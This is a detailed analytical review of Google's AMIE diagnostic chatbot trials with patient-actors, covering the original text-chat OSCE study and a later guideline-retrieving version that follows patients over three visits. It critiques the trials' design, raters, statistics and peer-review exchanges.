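
### Medical knowledge without a manual

The original AMIE drew its medical knowledge from PaLM 2 and the fine-tuning, and did not look up guidelines or anything else during a conversation with a patient. Its developers did use web search to write the training cases, drawing on passages that PaLM 2 classified as relevant, whether they came from a guideline, a hospital's website or another source.

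Zhu and colleagues instead designed APP to read the MSD Manual while it talks to the patient. A doctor can open the same page and see why a disease is on APP's list. If the manual's editors revise their advice on dizziness, APP can use the new text the same day, while AMIE would need retraining or a new instruction. Tu and colleagues say future systems need access to current clinical information.

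One clear advantage of AMIE's approach is that it writes a new differential diagnosis before every reply and can add any disease it learned about in training, whereas APP appears to be tied to its first manual page. Whether AMIE adds the right disease depends on its underlying model, PaLM 2, which was much weaker than the models now available.

Google's researchers later changed both parts of the design. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026) describes a version that uses clinical guidelines to plan care over several visits. Its developers still used simulated dialogues to fine-tune the part that talks to patients. For the Boston clinic, Brodeur and colleagues dropped the medical fine-tuning and adapted a newer general model using feedback from clinicians and test conversations with simulated patients.

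## The AMIE trial with patient-actors: history, diagnosis and communication

In their *Nature* paper, Tu and colleagues compared AMIE with 20 primary care physicians who interviewed the same patient-actors by text chat. AMIE produced more accurate lists of possible diagnoses, and both the actors and a panel of specialists preferred its conversations on nearly every measure. But AMIE diagnosed patients about as well from the physicians' interviews as from its own. The trial is therefore good evidence that AMIE could diagnose these cases, but much weaker evidence that it asks better questions than a doctor.

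### How the trial worked

Tu and colleagues collected 159 written cases of the kind medical schools prepare for an OSCE. Of these, 75 came from India, 70 from Canada and 14 from the UK. The cases included 33 digestive, 32 respiratory, 32 neurological and 31 cardiac, plus 16 in general internal medicine and 15 in urology, obstetrics and gynaecology. The researchers left out children, psychiatry, intensive care and hospital inpatients. Every case had a correct diagnosis and a set of acceptable alternatives.

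Ten physicians and ten actors took part in Canada, and another ten of each in India. The physicians had a median of seven years' experience since finishing their training. For each case, one actor held two chats in random order, one with AMIE and one with a physician in the same country, so the difficulty of the case affected both. The actors were told to end each chat within 20 minutes, but not which chat was with AMIE. AMIE and the physicians were instructed not to reveal whether they were human.

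After each chat, AMIE or the physician filled in a form with three to ten possible diagnoses, most likely first, along with recommended tests, treatment and follow-up. Three specialists in the relevant field, from a pool of 33, then read both transcripts and both forms in random order, without labels showing which came from AMIE. They also had the answer key. A diagnosis counted as correct if a majority of the three judged it so, and every other rating was the median of their scores.

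The actors were medical students, residents (doctors still training in a specialty) and nurse practitioners. Tu and colleagues call them "lay participants" in the supplement, which is a loose description, since people with medical training know which details matter and how to order them. They accept that the actors may have described their symptoms with more structure and clinical detail than real patients would. This would have helped both AMIE and the physicians, so the comparison is still fair.

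### What changed after the preprint

The January 2024 preprint reported an earlier stage of the same trial, so two sets of numbers are in circulation.

| | Preprint, 2024 | *Nature*, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 149 | 159 |
| Specialists | 23 | 33 |
| Specialists rating each case | 1 | 3 |
| Specialists' measures on which AMIE did better | 28 of 32 | 30 of 32 |
| Actors' measures on which AMIE did better | 24 of 26 | 25 of 26 |
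| Average length of a physician's list | 5.39 | 5.36 |

*Nature* published the referees' reports and the replies in a *Peer Review File*. One anonymous referee called it a major weakness that the manuscript did not give the number of specialists or mention any double rating, and also objected that nearly every patient had a disease. Tu and colleagues added ten cases to address the second objection, and the published version has three raters for every case.

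The extra raters seem to have changed some of the results. In the preprint, Tu and colleagues found a significant lead for AMIE in diagnosis among the cases played in Canada but not among those played in India. In the published version, the lead is significant in both countries, and the statistical evidence is stronger for India. The specialties with the biggest gaps also changed, from respiratory and cardiac cases to respiratory and internal medicine cases. The interviews for the first 149 cases were apparently the same in both versions, so relying on a single specialist had probably added a good deal of noise. AMIE still led overall, which is reassuring, but results for any one country or specialty are less reliable.

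Both AMIE and the physicians scored somewhat higher in Canada. To find out why, Tu and colleagues had actors in both countries play the same 40 cases. Neither AMIE nor the physicians did significantly better on these in one country than in the other, so the higher scores in Canada were probably due to easier cases.

### AMIE's lead in diagnosis

AMIE's top-k accuracy was higher than the physicians' for every k from 1 to 10. Tu and colleagues plot the accuracies as curves, and in the text they give p-values instead of percentages. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if AMIE and the physicians were equally accurate, and a result is conventionally called "significant" when it is below 0.05. After a correction for running several tests, the p-value was 0.0017 for the first diagnosis on the list and 0.0003 or less for every longer list. Chance is therefore a poor explanation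 for the gap, but p-values don't measure the gap's size.

A screenshot of the rating form in the preprint shows how the scoring worked. In the example, the patient has a fever, sweats and a headache, and the correct diagnosis is influenza. The list of proposed diagnoses starts with viral meningitis and bacterial meningitis, and "severe influenza" is third. The specialist grades how close the list came to the correct diagnosis and ticks the entries that match. This list would count as correct for top-3 accuracy and probably as incorrect for top-1.

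Tu and colleagues found in the preprint that AMIE's lead remained significant when they counted only very close or exact matches, so the generous definition of a match does not explain it. The lead disappeared only when they also accepted diagnoses that were loosely related and unlikely to help.

The comparison beyond the fifth place is less fair. AMIE always listed ten conditions, while the physicians listed 5.36 on average. The form invited them to list up to ten plausible diagnoses, so a physician who stopped at five was following the instructions. That physician's top-10 accuracy is the same as their top-5 accuracy, while AMIE has five more chances to include the right condition. If AMIE and the physician were equally accurate over the first five places, and each of AMIE's further guesses were right in another 2% of cases, AMIE would lead by ten percentage points in top-10 accuracy only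 because its list was longer.

The anonymous referee added that few patients in primary care need a list of ten possible diagnoses. Long lists can also lead to unnecessary tests. But the more important result is AMIE's lead when only the first three diagnoses are counted, and list length cannot explain that lead because every physician named at least three conditions.

### What the automatic rater found

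Tu and colleagues also scored the lists with Med-PaLM 2, another Google language model. They gave it a predicted diagnosis and the correct one and asked whether the prediction was right. By this measure, AMIE's lead was not significant over the first three places (p = 0.14, 0.07 and 0.06), but it was significant from the fourth place on.

The difference still favours AMIE (p = 0.06), and these figures do not show that the physicians were equally good. But they weaken the case for AMIE for two reasons. Med-PaLM 2 and AMIE both derive from PaLM 2, so any bias in Med-PaLM 2's marking would more likely have helped AMIE. Med-PaLM 2 was also given only the names of the diseases, whereas the specialists read AMIE's long, well-organised replies, which may have led some of them to mark its diagnoses more generously.

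However, the specialists' verdict deserves more weight, because they knew much more medicine than a 2023 model and could recognise a diagnosis that was useful but not exact, which a yes-or-no question would reject. Still, AMIE's lead in the first three places on the diagnosis list depends partly on who marks the answers, and the automatic rater found AMIE's clearest lead in the places that many physicians had left blank.

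The lead also varied by specialty. It was significant at every k for respiratory cases and internal medicine, only for k above 5 for neurology, and never for cardiac or digestive cases. AMIE did worse than the physicians only in urology, obstetrics and gynaecology, but with 15 cases this could easily be chance. These groups are all small, so a non-significant result mostly means that there were too few cases to tell. The cardiac p-values, for example, ran from 0.06 to 0.09, and a few more cases might have moved them either way. Internal medicine had only 16 cases and the lead was still significant, which suggests a large gap there.

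### Too few patients without a disease

During peer review, Tu and colleagues added ten cases in which the patient had no worrying new diagnosis, such as constipation that had already cleared up and chest pain from known acid reflux. Only three of the original 149 cases had no disease as the correct answer. AMIE again appeared to do better on the ten new cases, but the difference was not significant.

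The anonymous referee called this the greatest limitation of the work in the *Peer Review File*. The referee estimated that well over 80% of the effort primary care puts into new symptoms goes into ruling disease out, and worried that if people used such a system at home, the way they use ChatGPT, many would come to believe they were seriously ill and demand tests they did not need.

The trial included too few healthy patients to detect this problem. Suppose a system wrongly suspects something serious in one healthy patient out of five. Only about 13 of the trial's 159 cases involved healthy patients, so the system would raise two or three false alarms. In a clinic where four out of five patients had nothing serious, it would raise about 25 in 159 visits.

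Adding more healthy patients would not fix this on its own, because top-k accuracy is the wrong measure for them. The form required at least three conditions, so a physician who believed nothing was wrong still had to name some. A list with "resolved constipation" first and nine diseases after it would count as a perfect answer. A more useful measure for healthy patients would be how often AMIE recommended an unnecessary scan or urgent visit. The specialists rated whether AMIE and the physicians had avoided inappropriate tests and treatments, and AMIE did better on both. But nearly all of those ratings concerned patients who were ill, for whom a test is much easier to justify.

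### Swapping the transcripts

AMIE's better diagnoses could have come from asking better questions or from making better use of the answers. To separate the two, Tu and colleagues had AMIE write a new list of diagnoses from the transcript of each physician's chat, then compared these lists with the ones AMIE had written after its own interviews.

AMIE's diagnosis lists were about equally accurate whether it used its own interviews or the physicians'. The p-value for the difference was 0.49 at every k, so there was no sign that its own interviews contained more useful information. Both sets of lists were significantly more accurate than the physicians' own. Tu and colleagues conclude that AMIE gathered information about as well as the physicians and interpreted it better.

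In another test, the researchers cut each conversation off after a certain number of turns and had AMIE diagnose the patient from what remained. The share of cases with the correct diagnosis among AMIE's first three levelled off within the first ten turns, whether AMIE or a physician had asked the questions. A turn is one message from either side, so ten turns contain about five from the doctor. AMIE and the physicians took a similar number of turns and drew a similar number of words from the actors, although AMIE wrote much more than the physicians did.

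Peter Szolovits, a computer scientist who refereed the paper, also concluded in the *Peer Review File* that AMIE's advantage lay in diagnosis, not in gathering the history. The results for Ask Patients with Patience and for Saley and colleagues' network suggest the same.

So the trial does not support the claim that AMIE asks better questions than doctors, at least if "better" means leading to a better diagnosis. This is a little surprising, because AMIE's training was partly meant to improve its questions. Matching physicians is still an achievement, but the evidence that it did so also has weaknesses.

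The lack of a detected difference does not show that the two sets of interviews were equivalent, and Tu and colleagues did not set a margin for equivalence. They also relied on the automatic rater, which had not detected a significant lead for AMIE over the first three places even where the specialists found a clear one, so it could also have missed a modest difference between the interviews.

The same problem affects the other half of the conclusion. By the automatic rater's scores, AMIE clearly beat the physicians only from the fourth place in the list on, where many physicians had stopped listing diagnoses. AMIE's better "interpretation" in this test may therefore be partly due to its longer lists. The specialists' ratings of AMIE's original lists suggest that length doesn't explain the whole advantage, but no specialist rated the lists AMIE wrote from the physicians' transcripts.

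A physician's transcript may also contain the physician's opinion. If a doctor ends the chat by telling the patient it sounds like asthma, AMIE can put asthma on its list without working it out. Cutting the conversations short helps, because physicians usually won't have announced a diagnosis within ten turns, and AMIE's accuracy had already levelled off by then.

The biggest problem may be that the cases were too easy to interview. If about five questions to a well-prepared actor are enough, almost any competent interviewer will get the necessary information, and an excellent one can't do noticeably better. A harder test would use patients like the one with lactose intolerance, who mentions milk only if asked. It would also help to reverse the swap and have physicians diagnose patients from AMIE's transcripts. If they diagnosed more accurately than from their own transcripts, AMIE's questions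 would be useful to doctors even if AMIE never made a diagnosis.

### One chest pain, two interviews

Tu and colleagues publish both chats for one case, which helps explain the results of the swap. The patient is a 45-year-old woman who had pain in the centre of her chest two hours earlier. The correct diagnosis is angina (pain from reduced blood flow to the heart) or a type of heart attack, and the acceptable alternatives are gallbladder disease and indigestion.

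The physician asked questions in eight messages and learned that the pain had come on while she was walking, got worse with walking and eased with rest, which is typical of angina. She had also felt sick, and her left arm had felt heavy. She smoked, and her father had had a heart attack in his fifties.

AMIE asked questions in only three messages, but it also learned about the smoking, the father's heart attack and the feeling in her left arm. Unlike the physician, it found out that she had been diagnosed with gallstones five years earlier. When the physician asked about medical conditions, the actor talked about her vitamins. But AMIE never learned that the pain had started while she was walking, because it did not ask what had brought it on.

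Each interview missed something that a careful doctor would want to know, but the gaps made little difference to the diagnosis because both interviews revealed the patient's chest pressure, heavy arm, smoking and family history. The physician ranked acute coronary syndrome first, which includes both heart attacks and unstable angina. AMIE ranked unstable angina first and a heart attack second. Both also listed gallbladder disease, although the patient's gallstones came up only in AMIE's interview.

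A longer list of possible diagnoses is not always more useful. AMIE's list of ten included three heart conditions and "atypical chest pain", which is closer to a description of the complaint than a diagnosis. Pulmonary embolism can kill quickly. The physician ranked it fourth, while AMIE ranked it tenth, after panic attack.

The physician and AMIE differed much more in their advice than in their diagnoses. The physician said the problem needed escalating, but told the patient to go to an emergency room "should your pain recur". AMIE told her to get an in-person examination immediately, and explained that this would probably involve a heart tracing and blood tests. AMIE's advice was clearly safer for somebody who may have had a heart attack two hours earlier, and this difference would not show up if only the diagnoses were compared.

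AMIE's message explaining all this was about 200 words long. The physician's final message was 28 words long and did not mention a possible cause. A rater would clearly prefer AMIE's message for explaining the condition, and in this case the longer message was also medically better. A single example chosen by the developers can't show how often the longer message was medically better.

### What the raters scored

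The 58 measures came from four rating forms. Tu and colleagues took three of these forms from established ways of assessing doctors, a clear improvement on the vague "fluency" scores used in earlier studies of medical chatbots.

| Form | Who filled it in | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| PACES (Practical Assessment of Clinical Examination Skills), from a British exam for physicians | Specialists, and actors for four items | Taking each part of the history, explaining clearly and accurately, diagnosis and plan; dealing with concerns, checking understanding, empathy, welfare |
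| GMCPQ (General Medical Council Patient Questionnaire), which British doctors use to collect feedback from patients | Actors | Politeness, listening, putting the patient at ease, explaining, sharing decisions, honesty, confidentiality, and whether the patient would see this doctor again |
| PCCBP (Patient-Centred Communication Best Practice), from a published review | Specialists, and actors for the items on the relationship | Building a relationship, gathering and giving information, making decisions, responding to emotions, helping patients manage their illness |
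| Diagnosis and management | Specialists | Quality of the list, tests, treatment, follow-up, whether the patient needed a video or in-person visit, and made-up statements |

The specialists rated AMIE significantly higher on 30 of their 32 measures. The two exceptions were correctly judging the need for a video or in-person visit, and avoiding confabulation, which means stating something false or referring to information nobody had provided. In the preprint, there was also no significant difference in avoiding inappropriate treatments or in recommending the right follow-up.

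Both exceptions matter for safety, because sending a patient to be examined is the main protection against what a text chat misses, and language models are known to make up facts. AMIE wrote far more than the physicians, so it had more chances to make something up, and it is mildly encouraging that the specialists did not catch it doing so significantly more often. But Tu and colleagues go too far when they call AMIE "non-inferior" on these measures. That term normally means that researchers chose in advance how much worse a result could be and then ruled out anything beyond that limit. Tu and colleagues describe only tests for a difference, and these showed no significant difference.

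The actors preferred AMIE on 25 of 26 measures. The exception was acknowledging mistakes, an item that applied only if the doctor had made a mistake and somebody had pointed it out. But the actors rated both AMIE and the physician on this item in 46 cases, more than a quarter of the total. It seems unlikely that both had made a mistake and been told about it in so many short chats. Some actors were probably giving a general impression of the doctor instead of answering the question.

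This could have happened on other measures too, and many of them overlap. Empathy has its own item in PACES and appears again in PCCBP, under both responding to emotions and expressing care. A rater who liked a conversation would tend to score it well on all of these, so AMIE's better scores on 55 of 58 measures are not 55 independent results.

The count also doesn't show how much the gaps varied. *Human-Computer Interaction*, a review of AI and communication in healthcare (Clay, Da Custodia Steel and Jacobs, 2024), gives approximate percentages for the preprint. Specialists gave the top rating for empathy to about 50% of AMIE's consultations and 15% of the physicians'. For using appropriate language, the favourable ratings were 98% and 90%, so AMIE had little room to do better than the physicians. These numbers are only a rough guide, since the review gives two different figures for how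 often AMIE got the top rating for clarity.

### Better history-taking that did not help

The specialists also preferred AMIE on all five measures of history taking: the presenting complaint, systems review, past illnesses, family history and medicines. This seems to contradict the swap test, in which AMIE's interviews were no more useful than the physicians'.

The wording of the form probably explains much of this. To get full marks, the doctor had to take the history in a "thorough, systematic, fluent and professional manner", and the lowest mark was for seeming unsystematic, unpractised and unprofessional. Most of these words describe how the interview looks to another doctor. A physician who types short questions in an unusual order, with spelling mistakes, may seem less practised but still find out everything that matters.

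AMIE may also have taken better histories in ways the swap test couldn't detect, because the test measured only diagnostic accuracy. Asking about medicines, for instance, often doesn't help with the diagnosis but prevents a dangerous prescription. Counting how many facts the doctor uncovered from a checklist of the important ones in each case would have settled the question more directly. The specialists had notes on what a good history should include, but they used them to give an overall score.

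Tu and colleagues report that the specialists mostly agreed with each other. Agreement was "substantial" or better on 31 of the 32 measures, and moderate on taking the medication history. But the researchers measured agreement only on whether AMIE had done at least as well as the physician. For the presenting complaint, the agreement score of 0.87 corresponds to two specialists giving the same answer about 94% of the time. Two specialists would agree perfectly if both thought AMIE and the physician were equally good in every case, or if one always thought AMIE was slightly better and the other always thought it was much better. High agreement therefore shows that few specialists thought AMIE was worse, but it is little evidence of how much better they thought it was.

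### The trouble with typing

The physicians rarely take a history by text chat. Tu and colleagues point out that doctors may be more used to taking one by telephone or video, and mostly use text for things like repeat prescriptions and test results. The physicians had two practice sessions, which were not meant as formal training or to help them perform at their best, while AMIE had trained on thousands of simulated text chats. Tu and colleagues accept that the physicians might have done better with comparable preparation.

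The time limit made this worse. The physicians' chats averaged 20 turns and could last no more than 20 minutes, which leaves about a minute for each message if the chat uses all of its time. In that minute a physician has to read, think and type, so writing a sentence of sympathy may leave time for one fewer question. A language model can produce a long, well-organised paragraph in seconds, so AMIE needs very little time to be thorough and sympathetic.

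AMIE's replies were significantly longer than the physicians'. Tu and colleagues suggest that readers may have taken the length and structure as a sign of more effort, much as patients tend to be happier when a doctor spends more time with them. They do not report a comparison that controls for length. One could test this by shortening AMIE's messages to the length of the physicians', keeping the medical content, and having new specialists rate them. If AMIE's lead in empathy shrank sharply, length probably accounted for much of it.

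AMIE's style may also have revealed to the actors that it was a machine. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that its replies were notably different from the physicians', which limits how blind the trial was. Szolovits pointed out that they had missed a chance to have the actors guess whether they were chatting with AMIE or a physician. Without those guesses, nobody can tell whether the ratings changed when an actor suspected a machine. Suspicion could have raised or lowered the ratings, since some people are impressed by an AI doctor and others distrust one.

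Tu and colleagues defend the format by arguing that most people use language models through text chat. Szolovits doubted that typing would be a natural way for patients to communicate except in very limited circumstances. They replied that it also made the blinded comparison possible, since a voice or a face would have revealed the physician at once.

The trial was well suited to testing whether people typing to AMIE get worse care than people typing to a doctor, and on these cases they did not. It can't establish whether AMIE communicates better than doctors do, because doctors usually also rely on tone of voice, facial expression and noticing when a patient looks frightened. The trial shows that AMIE writes more empathetic messages than doctors who are typing against the clock, but people have quoted results like these as if they showed that AI is more empathetic than doctors.

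The same handicap weakens the finding on history taking. AMIE gathered as much useful information as physicians who could neither see nor hear the patient. In a consulting room, the physician might notice that a patient is pale or short of breath before asking anything. A comparison with physicians who consult by text every day would be fairer and would keep the actors blinded. Video consultations would be closer to the physicians' normal practice, but would reveal to the actors which consultations were with a human.

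### Specialists as judges

The anonymous referee in the *Peer Review File* also objected to using specialists as judges. Specialists see a small, selected group of patients who are much more likely to be seriously ill. A cardiologist may expect tests for a chest pain that a family doctor would reasonably watch for a week. If so, the specialists would have marked the family doctors down for not ordering tests and AMIE up for ordering them. The referee added that generalists tend to be more patient-centred and have more experience of judging communication, so they would have been a more natural choice for those forms.

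This objection seems strongest for the plans of care. Most of the actors were playing somebody with a real disease, so specialists who suspected disease were usually right in this trial, and AMIE's readiness to investigate would have looked like good judgement. Generalists could rate the same transcripts with little extra work, since the transcripts already exist. Adding many more healthy patients would take more work, but it would show whether AMIE can also avoid recommending unnecessary care.

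One referee, Szolovits, praised the work as innovative and careful. The other, who was anonymous, called it a major milestone but wanted the paper to include AMIE's weaker results with simulated patients who had limited English. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the trial and employed all of its authors. Tu and colleagues have not released AMIE's code or weights because they consider unmonitored medical use unsafe. The referees could try AMIE through a testing programme, but other researchers would need Google's cooperation to repeat the trial.

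## AMIE with clinical guidelines over several visits

The first AMIE gave advice on tests and treatment without looking anything up, and it treated each consultation separately. In June 2026, *Nature* published *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, which describes a version that looks up guidelines and follows a patient over three visits. In a trial with patient-actors, specialists approved of this version's plans more often than those of primary care physicians. Part of its advantage was on measures of agreement with guidelines, and such agreement is only a rough indicator of good care.

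### A fast agent and a slow one

The new AMIE consists of two agents, language-model programs with separate jobs. Both run on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. The dialogue agent talks with the patient and replies within a few seconds. The management agent takes more than a minute to plan investigations, treatment and follow-up. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same work, compares the agents to the fast and slow thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described.

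The dialogue agent plans, drafts and revises each reply, much as the first AMIE did. It also carries notes from one visit to the next, with a summary of the patient, the current differential diagnosis and the latest management plan. Before ending a visit, it checks whether it has enough information to support both the diagnosis and the plan.

The developers again trained AMIE largely on simulated consultations, this time in series of up to three visits with test results in between. Clinicians and a larger Gemini model then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one in each. The developers trained a separate model to predict these choices, then used reinforcement learning to train AMIE to write answers that this model scored highly.

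### From 627 documents to a plan

The management agent has a library of 527 documents from NICE and 100 from BMJ Best Practice, a British reference tool for clinicians that falls back on expert opinion where evidence is scarce. The library contains about 10.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads), five times as many as Gemini could take in at once. The agent therefore has to select:

1. In advance, a model writes a title and abstract for each document, naming the patients, conditions and drugs it covers.
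2. For each patient, the agent writes up to five search queries. These should cover likely and less likely diagnoses, existing illnesses and possible drug interactions.
3. Software compares the queries with the abstracts and takes the best matches from NICE and BMJ in turn, up to 256,000 tokens. This comes to about six documents on average.
4. Meanwhile, the model writes four draft plans without seeing any of the documents.
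5. In a final step, the model reads the documents in full, analyses the case, sets goals and merges the drafts into one plan with citations.

On 20 cases that the developers set aside for tuning, the search found more than 90% of the documents the case writers had in mind. The order of the steps is a weaker point, because the model drafts plans from what it learned in training and uses the guidelines only at the end, when it is instructed to "support" the final plan with them. A doctor who decides first and looks up the guideline afterwards may also find support for what they already wanted to do. The developers chose this order to save time, and judged that the drafts made the plans more comprehensive.

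The software lets AMIE cite only documents it has just retrieved, so it cannot cite a guideline that doesn't exist. But it can still cite a real document that doesn't support the recommendation, or miss something important in a document it cites.

The supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* includes a plan for a fictional patient with undiagnosed pheochromocytoma, a rare tumour that raises blood pressure. The plan lists questions and measurements for the visit, tests to order, treatment and advice. Ten of its 14 items have citations, and five of those cite BMJ's page on the tumour. A referee in the *Peer Review File* compared the plan with BMJ's advice and found that it omitted genetic testing and did not address whether the patient was in a hypertensive crisis (dangerously high blood pressure). The possible crisis is more urgent, because genetic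 testing can wait until doctors have confirmed the diagnosis. The published supplement acknowledges both omissions.

### How the plan reaches the conversation

The dialogue agent requests a new plan every few turns and keeps talking while it waits, so its plan may be a few turns out of date. When another referee raised this concern, the researchers replied that the plan usually stays the same from turn to turn, and that the dialogue agent always has the full conversation and can depart from the plan. The management agent writes the final plan after the chat ends, so the patient may never hear some of it.

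The plan can also affect what AMIE asks, because its first list may include questions. In the pheochromocytoma example, the plan includes questions for the dialogue agent to ask about pallor, anxiety and low blood pressure on standing, and cites BMJ. But the dialogue agent writes the differential diagnosis without consulting the library, and guidelines influence its questions only through the plan. Ask Patients with Patience takes both the differential diagnosis and the questions from the MSD Manual.

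One advantage of AMIE over APP is that it writes new search queries whenever it updates the plan. If a patient mentions a new symptom late, AMIE can retrieve a new document, whereas APP appears to keep its first page throughout. But the queries depend on what has already come up in the conversation. If the dialogue agent never asks about milk, for example, the management agent is unlikely to look up lactose intolerance.

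The guidelines probably did little to improve AMIE's questions. In tests with simulated patients, an automatic rater scored the way AMIE asked about family history favorably in 87% of visits without the management agent and 90% with it. One referee who tried AMIE found it slow, and wrote that it asked a lot of questions, like a medical student, rather than discerning ones that would narrow down the diagnosis. This is one person's impression, but in the first trial, AMIE's interviews also didn't lead to better diagnoses than the physicians' interviews.

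### A hundred cases, three visits each

The researchers used 100 cases, two for each of 50 conditions. In one case of each pair, the patient gave inconsistent information, had several diseases, or both. Clinicians in Canada prepared half the cases, and clinicians in India prepared the other half. Each case drew on one NICE document and one BMJ Best Practice document, and included a reference plan consistent with both.

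The 21 physicians, 11 in Canada and 10 in India, had a median of nine years' post-training experience. As in the first trial, the same actor played each case by text chat with both AMIE and a physician. The visits were about two days apart, even when they were weeks apart in the scenario. Physicians could take notes, reread earlier chats and search the same 627 documents, and they had no time limit after a chat ended.

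After each visit, AMIE or the physician filled in a form, where they now also had to name the most relevant guidelines. Thirty specialists from India and North America rated the forms and transcripts. As before, the specialists were blinded, and three of them rated each case.

### Where AMIE led and where it matched the physicians

The table gives the percentage of cases in which the specialists' median rating was favourable, for AMIE and then for the physicians.

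| Measure | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall plan appropriate | 95 / 72 | 96 / 80 | 98 / 81 |
| Treatments appropriate | 87 / 66 | 90 / 62 | 94 / 71 |
| Treatments precise enough | 96 / 62 | 95 / 65 | 95 / 67 |
| Investigations precise enough | 98 / 87 | 99 / 82 | 98 / 82 |
| Treatments agree with guidelines | 91 / 87 | 93 / 75 | 97 / 79 |
| Investigations agree with guidelines | 91 / 77 | 94 / 76 | 93 / 82 |
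| Chose applicable guidelines | 91 / 87 | 92 / 94 | 91 / 92 |

*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* reports that AMIE did significantly better on all but the last of these measures at every visit. AMIE also recommended appropriate investigations more often at the second and third visits. Its plans were more often free of significant errors only at the third visit (98% against 89%), and it avoided inappropriate treatments more often only at the second (99% against 91%).

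AMIE was better than the physicians at recommending the right things, but only about as good at choosing guidelines and avoiding inappropriate investigations. The physicians were slightly better at avoiding them at the third visit (90% against 88%).

Two of the reported p-values do not fit the percentages. For appropriate follow-up at the second visit, AMIE scored 100% and the physicians 97%, with a p-value below 0.001. They differed in only three of the 100 cases. If the two were equally good, all three differences would favour the same side one time in four, so the p-value should be about 0.25. A referee had questioned a similar figure in the first manuscript. AMIE's lead of 91% to 87% for treatments that agreed with guidelines is also too small for a p-value of 0.014. The physicians' 87% may be a misprint, since Palepu and colleagues reported 89% against 75% for the same measure in the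 preprint.

The preprint used ten specialists instead of 30, and AMIE's lead on the overall plan was significant only at the first visit. Its lead in precise treatments was already large at all three visits, so that finding is more stable. Google's summary is more cautious than the published table. Google says that AMIE matched the physicians in overall management reasoning and did better on precision and agreement with guidelines.

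Precision means naming the antibiotic, dose, duration and route instead of writing "prescribe an antibiotic". This detail is useful, but AMIE's instructions asked for names, doses and dates, while the physicians had to type everything out. In a clinic, ordering software often fills in the dose, and pharmacists check it. The researchers expect such software to help AMIE too, but it would probably be more helpful to a physician who types short notes.

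Specialists and actors also rated ten aspects of managing an illness over time, such as adjusting the plan and sharing decisions with the patient. On a typical aspect, AMIE did better in 47% of cases, the physician did better in 7%, and most of the rest were ties. The researchers developed the rating form themselves, and nobody has yet tested it in a real clinic.

### One patient over three visits

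*Detailed view of two sample scenarios*, another supplement to the *Nature* paper, follows a 53-year-old accountant who has had pain in her fingers and feet for four months. The diagnosis is rheumatoid arthritis, in which the immune system attacks the joints.

At the first visit, the physician asks about other symptoms and family history, and by the third message proposes tests for rheumatoid arthritis. AMIE asks more about the pain, learns that the patient's joints are swollen and stiff in the mornings, and offers to refer her to a rheumatologist. They order nearly the same blood tests and X-rays and select the same three guideline documents. Neither asks about smoking, a risk factor for the disease, although she has smoked for 30 years.

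The main difference is the timing of the referral. The physician tells her that it may depend on the results. AMIE recommends expediting it, because waiting could lead to irreversible joint damage.

By the second visit, her pain has risen from 6 to 8 out of 10 and ibuprofen is not helping much. At the third visit, her pain is back to 6, and she is taking methotrexate, which suppresses the immune system, and a low dose of the steroid prednisone. Her treatment changed from a painkiller to drugs that act on the disease because the painkiller wasn't helping enough and doctors had identified the cause.

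The case writers decided on this change in advance. If the doctor forgets to order tests at the first visit, the script suggests that the patient might get them in an emergency room. The script for the third visit has her on methotrexate regardless of what the doctor prescribed. This keeps the later visits comparable, but a bad plan can't make her worse. The trial can therefore measure whether each plan looks right to a specialist, but not whether it would work.

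The script also shows that a precise plan can be unrealistic. AMIE's plan is to see her again in two to four weeks to discuss the rheumatologist's findings, but by the third visit she is still waiting to see the rheumatologist.

AMIE's form also differed from what it told her. The form recommended low-impact exercise, stress management, and paracetamol if ibuprofen upset her stomach, none of which came up in the chat. The physician suggested paracetamol in the chat but left it off the form. The specialists read the transcripts too, but any who relied mainly on the forms would have given AMIE credit for advice the patient never received.

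One referee called this physician's behaviour "highly questionable" and had shown the chat to other doctors, who were also concerned. The same referee thought the physician in the other sample case behaved much more like a real doctor. If many of the physicians were as brief as the first, AMIE's lead is weaker evidence about ordinary care.

### Questions about medicines

The researchers also wrote RxQA, a test of 600 multiple-choice questions based on American and British drug information. AMIE and the physicians answered with and without access to this information. When they had access, the physicians received the right drug label for each question, while AMIE had to find it.

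| Questions | AMIE, without / with labels | Physicians, without / with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Easier (282) | 52.8% / 73.8% | 46.5% / 67.4% |
| Harder (318) | 50.6% / 57.9% | 41.5% / 47.8% |

AMIE's lead was significant only on the harder questions. Gemini 1.5 Flash, the model underlying AMIE, wrote the questions, and the researchers kept those it answered correctly with the label and incorrectly without it. A referee worried that this favoured AMIE. But pharmacists revised the questions and answers, and AMIE and the physicians gained about equally from the labels overall (13.6 and 13.2 percentage points), so the bias may not have been large.

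The questions test knowledge of drug labels more than judgement about treatment. In the published example, a woman has hives, swelling and low blood pressure after a bee sting, and the test-taker must choose the right dose of an antihistamine. A doctor would first give adrenaline, which is not among the options.

Newer models also need the labels less. GPT-5 scored 71.7% on the American questions without labels, about the same as AMIE's 72.0% with them.

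### What the management agent added

The trial compared the complete system with physicians, so it can't show how much the guidelines contributed. The researchers tested this separately, with simulated patients and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the rater.

When the dialogue agent had only a simple prompt, adding the management agent raised the share of appropriate plans from 70% to 79%. In the full version used in the trial, which plans and revises each reply, adding it lowered the share from 76% to 72%, though this drop could be chance. The medical training improved AMIE's history taking but seems to have lowered the share of appropriate plans, which was 79% when the same full system used the original Gemini 1.5 Flash.

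Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 95% with a simple prompt, no medical training and no guidelines. But it graded its own output, which probably raised its score, and the test left out every measure of guideline use. In an earlier test on the 20 tuning cases, a different Gemini model rated the plans higher when AMIE retrieved guidelines. The researchers accept that better general models may make some of AMIE's extra parts unnecessary, but they still see a need for retrieval in any system meant for clinical use.

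### Is a plan that follows guidelines a good plan?

The researchers cite evidence that following guidelines improves care and can reduce deaths among people with complex chronic illnesses, but also that experienced clinicians depart from guidelines more often than novices do. Close agreement with guidelines could therefore reflect either excellent care or a beginner's reluctance to make exceptions.

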